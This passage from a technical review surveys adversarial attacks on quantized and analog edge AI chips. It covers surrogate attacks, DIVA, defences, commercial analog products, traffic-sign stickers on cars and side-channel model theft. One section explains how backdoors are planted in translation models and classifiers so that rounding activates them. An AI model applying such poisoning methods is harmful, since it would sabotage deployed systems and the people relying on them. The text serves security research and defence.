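The same attack procedure cut the accuracy of the 8-bit version by 47.3 points and that of the 32-bit version by 44.6 points, from 84.80% to 40.20%. With 1,000 images, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the results don't support Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Rounding did weaken the rival attacks.

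The comparison with those rivals is also uneven because the figures come from Costa and Pinto's experiments. The best score-based attack there, a version of Square that limits the Euclidean length of the change, lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 19.7 points. The average length of its changes was 0.75, whereas changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The other version of Square could change each pixel by only about a third as much as PGD. Boundary and GeoDA lowered accuracy more than the surrogate attack did, by 81.0 and 74.5 points, but they needed larger pixel changes and thousands of queries per image.

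The 50,000 images also favoured the attacker. They came from the CIFAR-10 training set, which has exactly 50,000 images, so the surrogate apparently learned from the same images as the target. Huckelberry and colleagues don't report a surrogate trained on the true labels without queries. If such a surrogate worked as well, an attacker with a public data set wouldn't need the device, and limiting access to it would give little protection.

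The attack was much weaker on a person detector. PGD reduced its accuracy from 86.10% to 75.70%, and the single-step method reduced it to 73.40%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with only two classes has a simpler boundary that is harder to cross. But in Costa and Pinto's tests, AutoAttack images generated on the 32-bit original reduced an 8-bit person detector's accuracy to 2.2%, so having only two classes does not prevent a strong attack.

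Poor surrogates are a more likely explanation. The person-detection surrogates were only about 70% to 72% accurate, while the target was 85.6% accurate. The single-step method's success also fits this explanation, since extra PGD steps would tune the images to the surrogate's mistakes.

### What ran on the boards

Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three commercial microcontroller boards and multiplied the average time by the number of queries each attack needs. The table gives the results in hours, with the faster version of Square for comparison.

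| Board | Copying, CIFAR-10 | Square, CIFAR-10 | Copying, person detector | Square, person detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 43.9 |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 | 35.3 | 1.2 | 23.6 |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 9.3 |

On the fastest board, the camera interface sets the pace. It delivers 30 images a second, so 50,000 images take 28 minutes.

Copying looks 20 times as fast as Square because the comparison assumes that the attacker wants to alter 1,000 images, which takes Square a million queries, or 1,000 per image. To alter a single image, Square would need about half a minute on the fastest board, while copying would need half an hour. Copying is faster only for more than about 50 images. It also has the advantage of working on devices that reveal no scores.

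Surrogate training and the PGD calculations don't need the board. For the steps that do, Huckelberry and colleagues describe a second microcontroller that imitates the camera, sends images to the target and reads the result from an output pin. They say they used it both to copy the model and to test the altered images, but they don't give accuracy separately for each board.

On digital hardware, it matters little if a paper doesn't say whether it measured accuracy on the board or in an emulator. An emulator that follows the same rounding rules produces the same integers as the board, so an accuracy figure from either should hold for the other. The board is needed mainly to measure how fast an attacker can query it. For an analog chip, accuracy under attack has to be measured on the chip itself or in a simulation checked against it.

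### Inputs that fool only the deployed version

Rounding also creates differences between a model and its 8-bit version that an attacker can target. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) compared three ImageNet classifiers with their 8-bit versions. Rounding lowered each classifier's accuracy by only 1.7 to 2.5 points, but it affected more images than that because it corrected some errors while introducing others. One network classified 1,510 of 30,000 images correctly before rounding and incorrectly afterwards, while 925 went from incorrect to correct. Across the three networks, 6.3% to 8.1% of images changed in one of these two ways.

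Their attack, DIVA, looks for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ that maximises

$$p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x) - c\, p_{\text{edge}}(y \mid x)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that one version of the network gives to the correct label, and $c$ sets how much weight the attacker puts on fooling the edge version. The search itself uses PGD steps with a limit of 8/255. In one example, the edge version took a pineapple for a pile of stones with 79.2% confidence, while the original still recognised the pineapple with 76.1% confidence.

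An image that fools the edge version of a network but not the original is hard for a company to investigate. Engineers usually check suspicious inputs on the original, which runs on a server and gives the right answer. A large company may also maintain thousands of slightly different edge versions for different devices, so finding the vulnerable ones takes time.

Hao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it fools the edge version of a model and leaves the original correct. DIVA succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of images, compared with 30.2% to 50.9% for ordinary PGD, which usually fooled both versions. DIVA fooled the edge version only 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points less often than PGD did, even though it also had to leave the original correct.

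These figures assume that the attacker has both the original network and the edge version. An attacker who has extracted only the edge version can use it to train a 32-bit surrogate of the original, and the success rate was then 71.1% to 96.2%. An attacker with neither network has to build two surrogates, and the success rate dropped to between 30.3% and 77.2%.

Hao and colleagues converted a face recognition network to 8 bits for a processor of the type found in phones and prepared the attacks on a server. The two versions of the network had nearly equal accuracy, 99.4% and 99.0%, but the DIVA attack succeeded on 98% of the test images.

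The simulated analog attack VADER follows the same principle, but it tunes its images to the errors of one chip, whereas a DIVA image should fool every device running the same 8-bit network.

### Backdoors that rounding activates

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network and can later activate. If rounding activates it, a developer who tests only the 32-bit version will find nothing wrong.

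Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built such backdoors into translation models. They first trained a model to behave maliciously, then calculated the range of values around each weight that round to the same number. Finally, they retrained the model on clean data but kept every weight inside its range. If the rounding step is 0.1, for example, a malicious weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2, so retraining can move it anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25. The finished model translates correctly at full precision, but rounding turns it back into exactly the malicious model.

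The models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, Dardini and colleagues found no translations that confused friend and enemy, but after rounding, up to 85.02% reversed the two. The messages were synthetic, and their repetitive wording may have made the backdoor easier to learn. The researchers describe the kinds of field hardware that would need a rounded model but didn't benchmark the attack on that hardware.

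Whether the backdoor survives depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits. An attacker who publishes a model on a public website has to guess which method its users will choose, unlike an insider who knows it in advance.

An attacker can also tamper with the quantization tool itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, do this with an attack called QURA, which needs no control over training. A tool normally rounds each weight to the nearest step. QURA's malicious code instead chooses whether to round up or down:

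$$\hat{w} = s\left(\left\lfloor \frac{w}{s} \right\rfloor + r\right), \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $r$ is the rounding choice. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 can become 0.2 or 0.3, both within one step of the original. The user normally gives the tool a small set of sample images, which it uses to set the range of values in each layer. QURA adds a small visual pattern to copies of these images and finds the weights whose rounding most affects the response to the pattern. It rounds some of these weights in the attacker's favour and uses the others to preserve ordinary accuracy.

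On a VGG-16 image classifier, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen answer every time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.8%. A preliminary experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that 8-bit rounding limits such an attack more than 4-bit rounding does. Over the same range of values, an 8-bit step is 17 times smaller than a 4-bit step, so each rounding choice changes a weight much less.

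Testing the rounded network instead of the original would expose the reversed translations that Dardini and colleagues describe, if the tests include such messages. It would probably miss QURA, because the rounded network behaves normally unless the input contains the pattern. A developer could look for weights that the tool did not round to the nearest step, but some legitimate tools also do this to improve accuracy, so rounding the original network again with a trusted tool is safer.

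### Defences that fit on a small device

Costa and Pinto tested six defences with different device requirements. The table covers three of them for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier. Both attacks, C&W and AutoAttack, used images prepared on a 32-bit network. C&W looks for small changes that cause an error, but in this test it made larger changes than AutoAttack.

| Defence | Needed on the device | No attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) | C&W (%) |
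|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 87.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Adversarial training | Nothing extra | 81.8 | 73.2 | 18.0 |
| Feature squeezing | Hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic | 83.0 | 70.6 | 71.4 |
| PixelDefend | More than 2 million extra parameters | 84.9 | 55.2 | 58.6 |

Adversarial training happens before quantization, so it adds no memory or computation on the device. It reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, by 5.7 points here and by about 12.5 points on the person detector. Whenever a defence of this type worked on the 32-bit network in the tests, it also worked after rounding to 8 or 16 bits.

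Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the protection from adversarial training survives rounding. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that rounding damages adversarially trained networks, while *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) reports that careful settings restore their full-precision robustness. The number of bits may explain part of the disagreement. Costa and Pinto tested only 8 and 16 bits, but they cite a study in which adversarially trained networks rounded to fewer than 5 bits became more vulnerable than their full-precision versions.

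Adversarial training also made DIVA much less effective. Its success rate against an adversarially trained network was only 12.8%, compared with 10.5% for PGD. But the edge version still classified only about 22% of images correctly under either attack. The training mostly made the two versions behave more alike, so an image that fooled one usually fooled the other, which helps engineers notice an attack more than it helps the device resist one.

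Feature squeezing cleans an image by reducing the number of colours and smoothing neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network. The full method also compares the network's outputs for the original and cleaned images and flags the input if they differ too much, so the network has to run twice. PixelDefend cleans the image with a second neural network, which would fill the 2 megabytes of storage on the example microcontroller even with 8-bit weights.

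The table's C&W results for feature squeezing and adversarial training come from different tests, so feature squeezing's much better result doesn't show that it is the stronger defense. Costa and Pinto made new adversarial images against each adversarially trained network. For feature squeezing and PixelDefend, they reused images made for the unprotected network because they expected the cleaning step to mask the gradient. An adaptive attacker would include the cleaning step in the calculation and look for changes that survive it. Even without such an attacker, feature squeezing reached only 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on the larger coffee images.

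An ensemble runs several networks and combines their answers. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) cites EMPIR, a proposed ensemble of networks with different precisions. On a microcontroller, adding a 4-bit copy to an 8-bit network increases the memory needed for weights by half, and adding a 32-bit copy instead makes it five times as large.

Costa and Pinto's results suggest that differences in precision alone would not help much. On the same AutoAttack images, the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network classified 7.1% correctly, the 16-bit one 8.0% and the 8-bit one 9.8%. A majority vote needs at least two correct answers, so a vote among these three could have been right on at most about 12% of the images.

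A device could also limit how fast it answers. Making 50,000 queries would take 14 hours at one answer per second, or 35 days at one per minute. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a limit works on a microcontroller. A camera processing live video can't wait a minute between answers, and an attacker could buy several devices and divide the queries among them, because every copy contains the same network.

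### Rounding compared with analog noise

Rounding and analog errors can both make a network seem robust when the attack was only weak. The 8-bit classifier seemed to resist Square until the attack used the 32-bit original, and Roy and colleagues' simulated crossbar lost most of its advantage once the attacker modelled it. On either kind of chip, high accuracy under attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has tried to get around the hardware's effect on the gradient.

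An 8-bit network's rounding errors are the same on every device and in every run, so an attacker who copies the network from one device can use that copy to attack every other device running it. Analog programming errors differ from chip to chip. A surrogate trained on one chip's outputs would learn some of that chip's errors, which could make an attack less effective on another chip. The same variation might disrupt a backdoor that depends on exact rounding, since a programming error can push a weight out of its intended range.

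It is still unknown how much protection this variation gives. The IBM experiment, in which images transferred well from a general model to the physical chip, suggests it may be small. No one seems to have published a direct test, in which images tuned on one analog chip are tried on several others.

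## What has been observed in products in use

By late 2026, few analog accelerators had reached finished products. Most makers were still offering evaluation kits or early access. Researchers who attacked products in everyday use mostly tested cars and digital processors.

### Analog chips on sale or in sampling

The American company Mythic stores weights in flash memory and multiplies inside the same cells. Its M1076 chip holds up to 80 million weights and needs no external memory. Mythic's product brief, *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2021), lists surveillance and drones among the intended uses. Flash keeps its contents without power, so anyone who steals a camera containing the chip also takes the whole network. The brief gives the chip's speed, power consumption and interfaces but mentions no protection for the weights.

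Mythic's web page *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* invites customers to evaluate its M1 platform and refers to silicon in 30 million production vehicles. That silicon is digital and comes from Videantis, a German company that Mythic acquired in January 2026. Videantis's managing director told Harold (2026, *Mythic and Videantis*) that the vehicles have a rear-view camera whose chip uses a design licensed from his company. These vehicles therefore provide no field experience with analog arrays.

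Mythic now plans to combine the two technologies. Its chief executive told Harold that analog hardware can do the matrix multiplication, which makes up 95% of the problem, and that a digital processor has to handle the rest. An attacker could then choose the easier target. For example, if each layer's results pass through the digital processor, its ordinary registers may leak them even if the analog array does not.

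TetraMem, another American company, uses RRAM. It reported a working 22-nanometre chip, the MLX200, and planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of 2026. According to *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026), the company has since finished designing a successor, the MLX300, and sent it for manufacture. The MLX300 should hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights.

An experimental chip that TetraMem built with the memory maker SK hynix and the University of Southern California suggests how products may deal with device errors. Each of its memristive cells stores only slightly more than 2 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*. A second group of cells compensates for programming errors in the first, which raises the precision to about 4 bits. A small image classifier on the chip scored 80.36%, the same as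 its 4-bit software version. Such compensation may also help attackers, because an attacker can model a chip more accurately from its weight file when the chip matches that file more closely.

The Dutch company Innatera seems closest to selling in volume. Its Pulsar chip went into production in the second quarter of 2025, and xpu.pub's *Pulsar Adds Hardware to Innatera's Neuromorphic AI Base* (2025) gives an expected price of less than $5 in large quantities. *Redefining the Cutting Edge* (Ramos, 2025) describes partners' devices that monitor motors, recognise gestures, or detect smoke and the presence of people. *Joya Design Takes Neuromorphic Chip from Design to Device* (Ramos, 2026) describes a sound module for cribs and strollers that classifies a baby's cries.

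Most of Pulsar is digital. Its analog engine holds about 16,000 parameters, compared with 177,000 in its two digital engines. It is unclear which engine runs the cry classifier. The chip has no non-volatile memory, so every product needs a separate flash chip to store the network while the power is off. Someone trying to steal the network would probably start there, because ordinary equipment can read the flash chip. If the product's designer encrypted the flash contents, the thief would have to attack Pulsar itself.

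In May 2025, EnCharge AI announced the EN100, a card for laptops and edge systems that performs more than 200 trillion operations a second at about 8.25 watts. By November 2026 the company had filled one early-access round and announced another, but Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, found no shipping date, price or sales figures.

The EN100 computes with switched capacitors, so of the chips described here it is the most similar to the charge-domain array whose supply current revealed a brain scan. That measurement would be harder to repeat on a complete card. The card achieves about 24 trillion operations per second per watt, while EnCharge's chief executive cites 150 for matrix multiplication alone in published chips. If the EN100's arrays reached 150, they would draw only about 1.3 of the card's 8.25 watts, and the current for memory, control and data movement would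 obscure the arrays' current.

A large language model may be easier to steal from the memory beside the chip than from the analog arrays. Peddie calculates that to run a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, the card has to read about 7 gigabytes from this memory for every token, or piece of text, which limits it to roughly 10 tokens a second. If the weights do stream this way, the entire model crosses the memory bus with each token, and an attacker could record it there unless the card encrypts the traffic. Analog computing doesn't prevent this when the model is too large for the arrays.

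Aspinity makes analog chips that detect particular sounds. eeNews Europe's *Aspinity signs new CEO for low power analog AI processor* reports that the company's AML100 was entering volume production at the time. EP&T's *Aspinity launches near-zero power monitoring solutions for automotive security* (2024) describes a dashcam kit that can monitor a parked car for weeks without affecting the car's battery. A second chip, the AML200, which detects keywords, alarms and breaking glass, was available as samples in July 2025. Adversarial inputs matter for such products because a burglar who could disguise the sound of breaking glass could evade detection without touching the device.

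Several other chips are at an earlier stage:

- POLYN was preparing evaluation kits for its first chip, which works without a clock or converters, according to Electronics Media's *POLYN Technology Announces First Silicon-Implemented NASP Chip*. This removes the converter leakage that several attacks exploit, and an attacker would also have no clock to help divide a power trace into steps.
- Weebit Nano demonstrated an in-memory computing board for researchers in November 2026, as Turudic (2026), in *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026*, reports.
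- The Chinese company Anatrix has tested a chip that solves matrix equations by letting a circuit settle into equilibrium, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026).

Jon Peddie Research's *neuromorphic the other ai processor* concludes that brain-inspired chips, a group that includes Innatera's, still lack "consistent production scale".

Makers present local processing as a privacy benefit. EnCharge AI (2025) promises assistants with "secure, private access to your data", and Innatera emphasises that its chips don't depend on the cloud. Local processing keeps recordings off a remote server, but it doesn't protect against someone who holds the device and measures its current. Innatera's product page, *Pulsar*, lists no security features. Marketing material is weak evidence of which protections a chip has, since makers may describe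 them only in datasheets or to customers under contract.

### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Researchers have tested finished products against adversarial inputs most systematically with traffic signs. Many cars read signs with a camera and show them to the driver, and researchers had repeatedly fooled similar networks with printed stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recogniser in real driving, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

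Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 car models from major brands and kept the models anonymous by agreement with the companies. They used hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from recognising it.

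The attackers knew nothing about the networks in the cars. They used two public object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates and designed stickers for each with three published methods, RP<sub>2</sub>, SIB and FTE. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods because none of the original researchers had released their code. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better against the surrogates.

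They then drove each car at 5 mph past the altered signs (a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign) on an empty rooftop car park, always on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The test did not measure whether a car would brake.

Not every car could read both signs, so the test covered five combinations of car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each combination against six attacks (three methods with each of two surrogates) and repeated every test three times.

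| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked, out of 6 | Remembers a sign that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 | Yes |

Two of the 30 attacks worked, a rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when stickers designed for one research model were tested on another. But the two successful attacks hid the stop sign from car C2 in all three runs. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

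An attack's success on research models poorly predicted its success on cars. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four cars. RP<sub>2</sub> had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. But 28 attacks failed in all three runs, 84 runs in total, so their average success rate must be low.

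Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognisers sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four of them. Different models from one brand may use different recognisers, so the true share could be lower than 33.2%.

### Why a car's memory matters

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store signs by location. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds of its disappearance.

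With such a memory, one glimpse of the sign is enough to defeat a hiding attack. The attacker has to fool the recogniser at every moment when it might detect the sign. In an appearing attack, which makes a car see a sign that doesn't exist, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the car has $n$ independent chances to detect the sign, the probabilities of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{k=1}^{n} h_k, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - a_k)$$

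where $h_k$ is the chance that the stickers hide the real sign at moment $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that the car detects the false one. With ten chances, stickers that work 90% of the time at each moment hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. A false sign that works just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time. Real chances are not independent, because stickers that work at 30 metres probably also work at 29, so hiding attacks should do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

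Earlier researchers usually averaged success over individual video frames, which hides this difference. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some published attacks with the memory included, rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the network.

Memory cannot fully explain the road results, though. C1 withstood all six attacks without such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The stickers probably failed in many cases because the cars' networks differ too much from the public surrogates. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor.

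The slow driving may also have made it easier for the cars to detect the sign. A car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance at which the tests began, but at 25 mph it takes less than 5 seconds. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, so a hiding attack might work better on a real street.

Read noise that changes from frame to frame could protect a car that remembers detected signs from attacks that hide real signs, but make it more vulnerable to false ones. An attacker with a 40% chance of fooling the noisy chip in each frame has a 92% chance, as calculated earlier, of getting a false sign detected at least once in five frames. To hide a real sign, the same attacker has to succeed in all five frames, and the chance of that is only 1%. Programming errors would have neither effect, because they stay the same in every frame.

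### Models taken from commercial processors

Researchers have also extracted information about networks from commercial digital processors. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reviews 30 to 40 representative studies of side channels. In one of the strongest results, an attack called BarraCUDA recovered the weights of convolutional layers from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA graphics processors.

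Other attacks recover the structure of a network instead of its weights. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines electromagnetic emissions with timing to tell network architectures apart. Recognising one of several known designs is much easier than measuring millions of unknown weights, but it can still help an attacker. Someone who knows that a camera runs a standard ResNet can train a surrogate starting from a public copy of that network.

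Researchers have studied both attacks on and defenses for Google's Edge TPU, a small digital accelerator for devices such as cameras. In 2025, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues published TPUXtract, a framework for extracting a network's hyperparameters, the settings that define its structure, such as the number and size of its filters. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which cites their work, proposes retrofitting Edge TPUs with side-channel protection.

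Protection would be harder to retrofit to a resistive array than to a digital processor. Software can reorder a digital processor's operations or add dummy ones, but reordering an array's inputs would not stop its cells' currents from depending on the weights.

Researchers carried out these attacks in laboratories with physical access to the hardware. The attacks show that commercial processors leak useful information, but not how often anyone steals a network this way. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one suspected case outside the laboratory, which did not involve measurements of a chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied OpenAI's models, though they note that nobody has confirmed this.

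### Incident records and legal duties

If public records of security incidents contained no cases of theft from analog chips, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Measuring a device's power use does not affect how it works, and the owner of a stolen camera may never learn that the thief wanted its neural network. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that such passive attacks are hard to detect, while attacks that disturb a device often leave traces, though a small fault in an analog array may be mistaken for a device error.

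Because few chips are in use, a lack of reported attacks is even less informative. If 50,000 devices are in use, thieves extract the network from one in 100,000 each year, and owners notice one theft in ten, the expected number of reports is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Even if attacks were ten times as common, the expected rate would be only one report every two years. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that new kinds of AI hardware, including brain-inspired and photonic chips, reach the market before anyone fully understands how they leak information.

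In 2024 the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements that connect to other devices or networks. As adopted, the act requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours, and to meet its main security requirements from 11 December 2027. Makers only have to report attacks they know about, so most silent measurements would go unreported.

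The act requires stored data to be kept confidential and gives encryption as an example. Encryption suits a product built around Pulsar, because the product's designer can encrypt the separate flash chip. It is harder to apply to an analog array, which cannot compute with weights encrypted by an ordinary cipher. A maker might argue that using a key to reorder the weights or change their signs meets the requirement, despite the known attacks on such keys.

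Microchip (2026) markets controllers for secure boot, which lets a device start only software its maker has approved, as a way to address the act and other mandates. Such a controller could stop an attacker from installing software that feeds chosen inputs to an accelerator, but it would not change the current the accelerator draws or stop an attacker from sending images through the camera connection.

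Passing a standard leakage test would not show how well an analog accelerator protects its weights and inputs. ISO 17825 applies to encryption modules, and its test detects leaks without measuring how much an attacker could learn from them. A useful certificate for an analog accelerator would have to state how many measurements an attacker needs to recover the weights or an input to a given accuracy.

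The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, so it largely excludes cars. The sign recognisers that Wang and colleagues tested would fall under the vehicle rules instead.
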